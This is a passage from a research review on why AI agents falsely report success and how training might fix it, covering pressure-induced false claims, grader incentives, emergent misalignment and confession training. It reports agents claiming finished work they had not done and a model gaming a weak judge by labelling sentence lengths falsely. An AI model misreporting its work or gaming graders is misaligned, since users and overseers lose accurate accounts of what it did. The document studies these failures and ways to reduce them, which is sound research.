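The user's request probably explains much of the difference. In the first three models that Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested, the rate was 85.0% when the request required the model to choose an answer. It was also high when the user pressed the model to conceal the failure, and close to zero when the wording was neutral. The tasks differed along with the type of pressure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But it suggests that models can recognize an announced failure and still claim success when the user pushes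 for it.

A general instruction to be transparent reduced false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. A required form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced them to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. As with "Wait", this required no training, so the models could already report most of these failures if the format gave them a place to do it. However, neither group included tasks on which the tool worked, so the instructions might also make models report failures that did not happen.

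### Rewards, prompts and training records

None of these researchers changed a model's training data, so their explanations for dishonest reports remain partly untested. Sethi and colleagues have the best evidence for their explanation, because they varied the failure signal and the prompt. Wang, Wang and Wu tried reminders, information about the current stage and extra reasoning, but none of these generally removed the errors.

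Smyth and colleagues suspect that rewards in reinforcement learning lead agents to make false claims about their work. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent did the work, and may score a claim of completeness above an honest account of a partial review. Yang, He and colleagues also note that developers can check whether code is correct more easily than whether a report is truthful. OpenAI blamed its graders for similar false claims by an earlier model, o3. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

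The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. This is weak evidence against the training, because OpenAI released no version without it for comparison. The reviews could also have been completed, so an agent had to notice that it had stopped early rather than that the task was impossible.

The usual practice of fine-tuning on agent runs that pass their tests could also contribute to the problem. Such a run can still end in a false report, as it did with the agent that pushed to the wrong branch. A model trained to imitate the run learns the false report along with the work, even if the training data includes the full log.

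Developers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same successful runs, one with the agents' original final reports and the other with reports corrected against the logs. They would then compare how often each copy makes false claims of success, leaves gaps undisclosed or falsely admits failure on new tasks. The conversations that Yang, He and colleagues studied contain material for a related experiment, since many include a false claim, the user's challenge and the agent's correction.

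### Wrong answers without a correction

A more serious worry is that training on wrong material could damage a model's behavior in general. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programs with security flaws, and the models began to behave badly on questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

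Fine-tuning on bad advice can also make a model less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

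Later work makes the effect look less mysterious and easier to avoid. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the harmful training examples, then scored how malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice.

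They also rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format alone reduced the share of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned. Stopping training early usually prevented misalignment while preserving over 90% of the performance on the training task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also cites several ways to reverse the effect quickly.

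In emergent misalignment data, the assistant ends with the harmful answer, whereas in retry data it retracts its mistake. A good process record also differs from emergent misalignment data in intent, because a chemist who chooses the wrong solvent is trying to make the reaction work, while an assistant that recommends a dangerous dose is harming the person who asked.

Li, Dai and colleagues changed the format of the harmful examples but did not add corrections. A version in which the assistant withdraws each bad answer and explains the mistake would show whether marking an error is enough to stop the spread. Without that experiment, it is reasonable to expect that marked mistakes are safe, but this has not been shown.

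Their result on similarity suggests that unmarked errors would matter most in logs of AI agents, which look very much like the work that future agents will do. A false report in one of these logs may have more influence than a wrong guess in an old notebook. This inference extends a finding about harmful answers to ordinary dishonesty, which may spread differently.

### Training a model to admit a failure

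The most direct experiment with marked errors used very little data. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote two conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one in which the assistant gives the right answer and one in which it gives a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant answers honestly. Because the two cases are equally common, a model can't do well by always confessing.

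The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, including the false answers, which deliberately taught it to be wrong some of the time. The habit of admitting errors carried over to much harder cases, in which the model admitted to secret instructions it had been told to conceal and seldom confessed to instructions it did not have. It could still carry out the secret instructions just as well. Masking the false answers, as in the confidence training that teaches a model to rate its wrong attempts, might teach a model to admit errors without also teaching it to make them.

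This comes closer to testing honesty than any of the studies of search traces, edit histories or agent runs, because the training text contains an explicit admission to another person. But the model admits its error only when asked directly, and a user who receives a confident report of a half-finished review may have no reason to ask.

OpenAI rewards models for admitting failures instead of giving them examples of such admissions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write a confession after the main answer. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, judges whether its answer did so, and names any uncertainties. The confession gets a separate reward that depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward its answer got, even if it admits the cheating.

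Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward, because a judge can check a specific admission more easily than it can find the fault unaided. In one experiment, users asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

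The researchers tested a newer round of training on several kinds of bad behavior it had not targeted. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say that it had failed an objective by doing so. Training had little effect on confessions when the model had not misbehaved, so the gain did not come from confessing to everything. Results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberately poor performance, but most of those cases were borderline.

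A confession does not make the main answer honest. In Barak and colleagues' example, someone who reads only the letter about the chef's new hobby still sees false word counts. To fix this, developers would have to show the user the confession or train the model to include the same admissions in its answer.

Confessions also work less well when the model does not know that it has failed. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to leave a failure out of their confessions when they had been confused than when they had knowingly broken the rules. Records of people discovering mistakes they had overlooked might help with those cases, but the confession training used the model's own answers and no such records.
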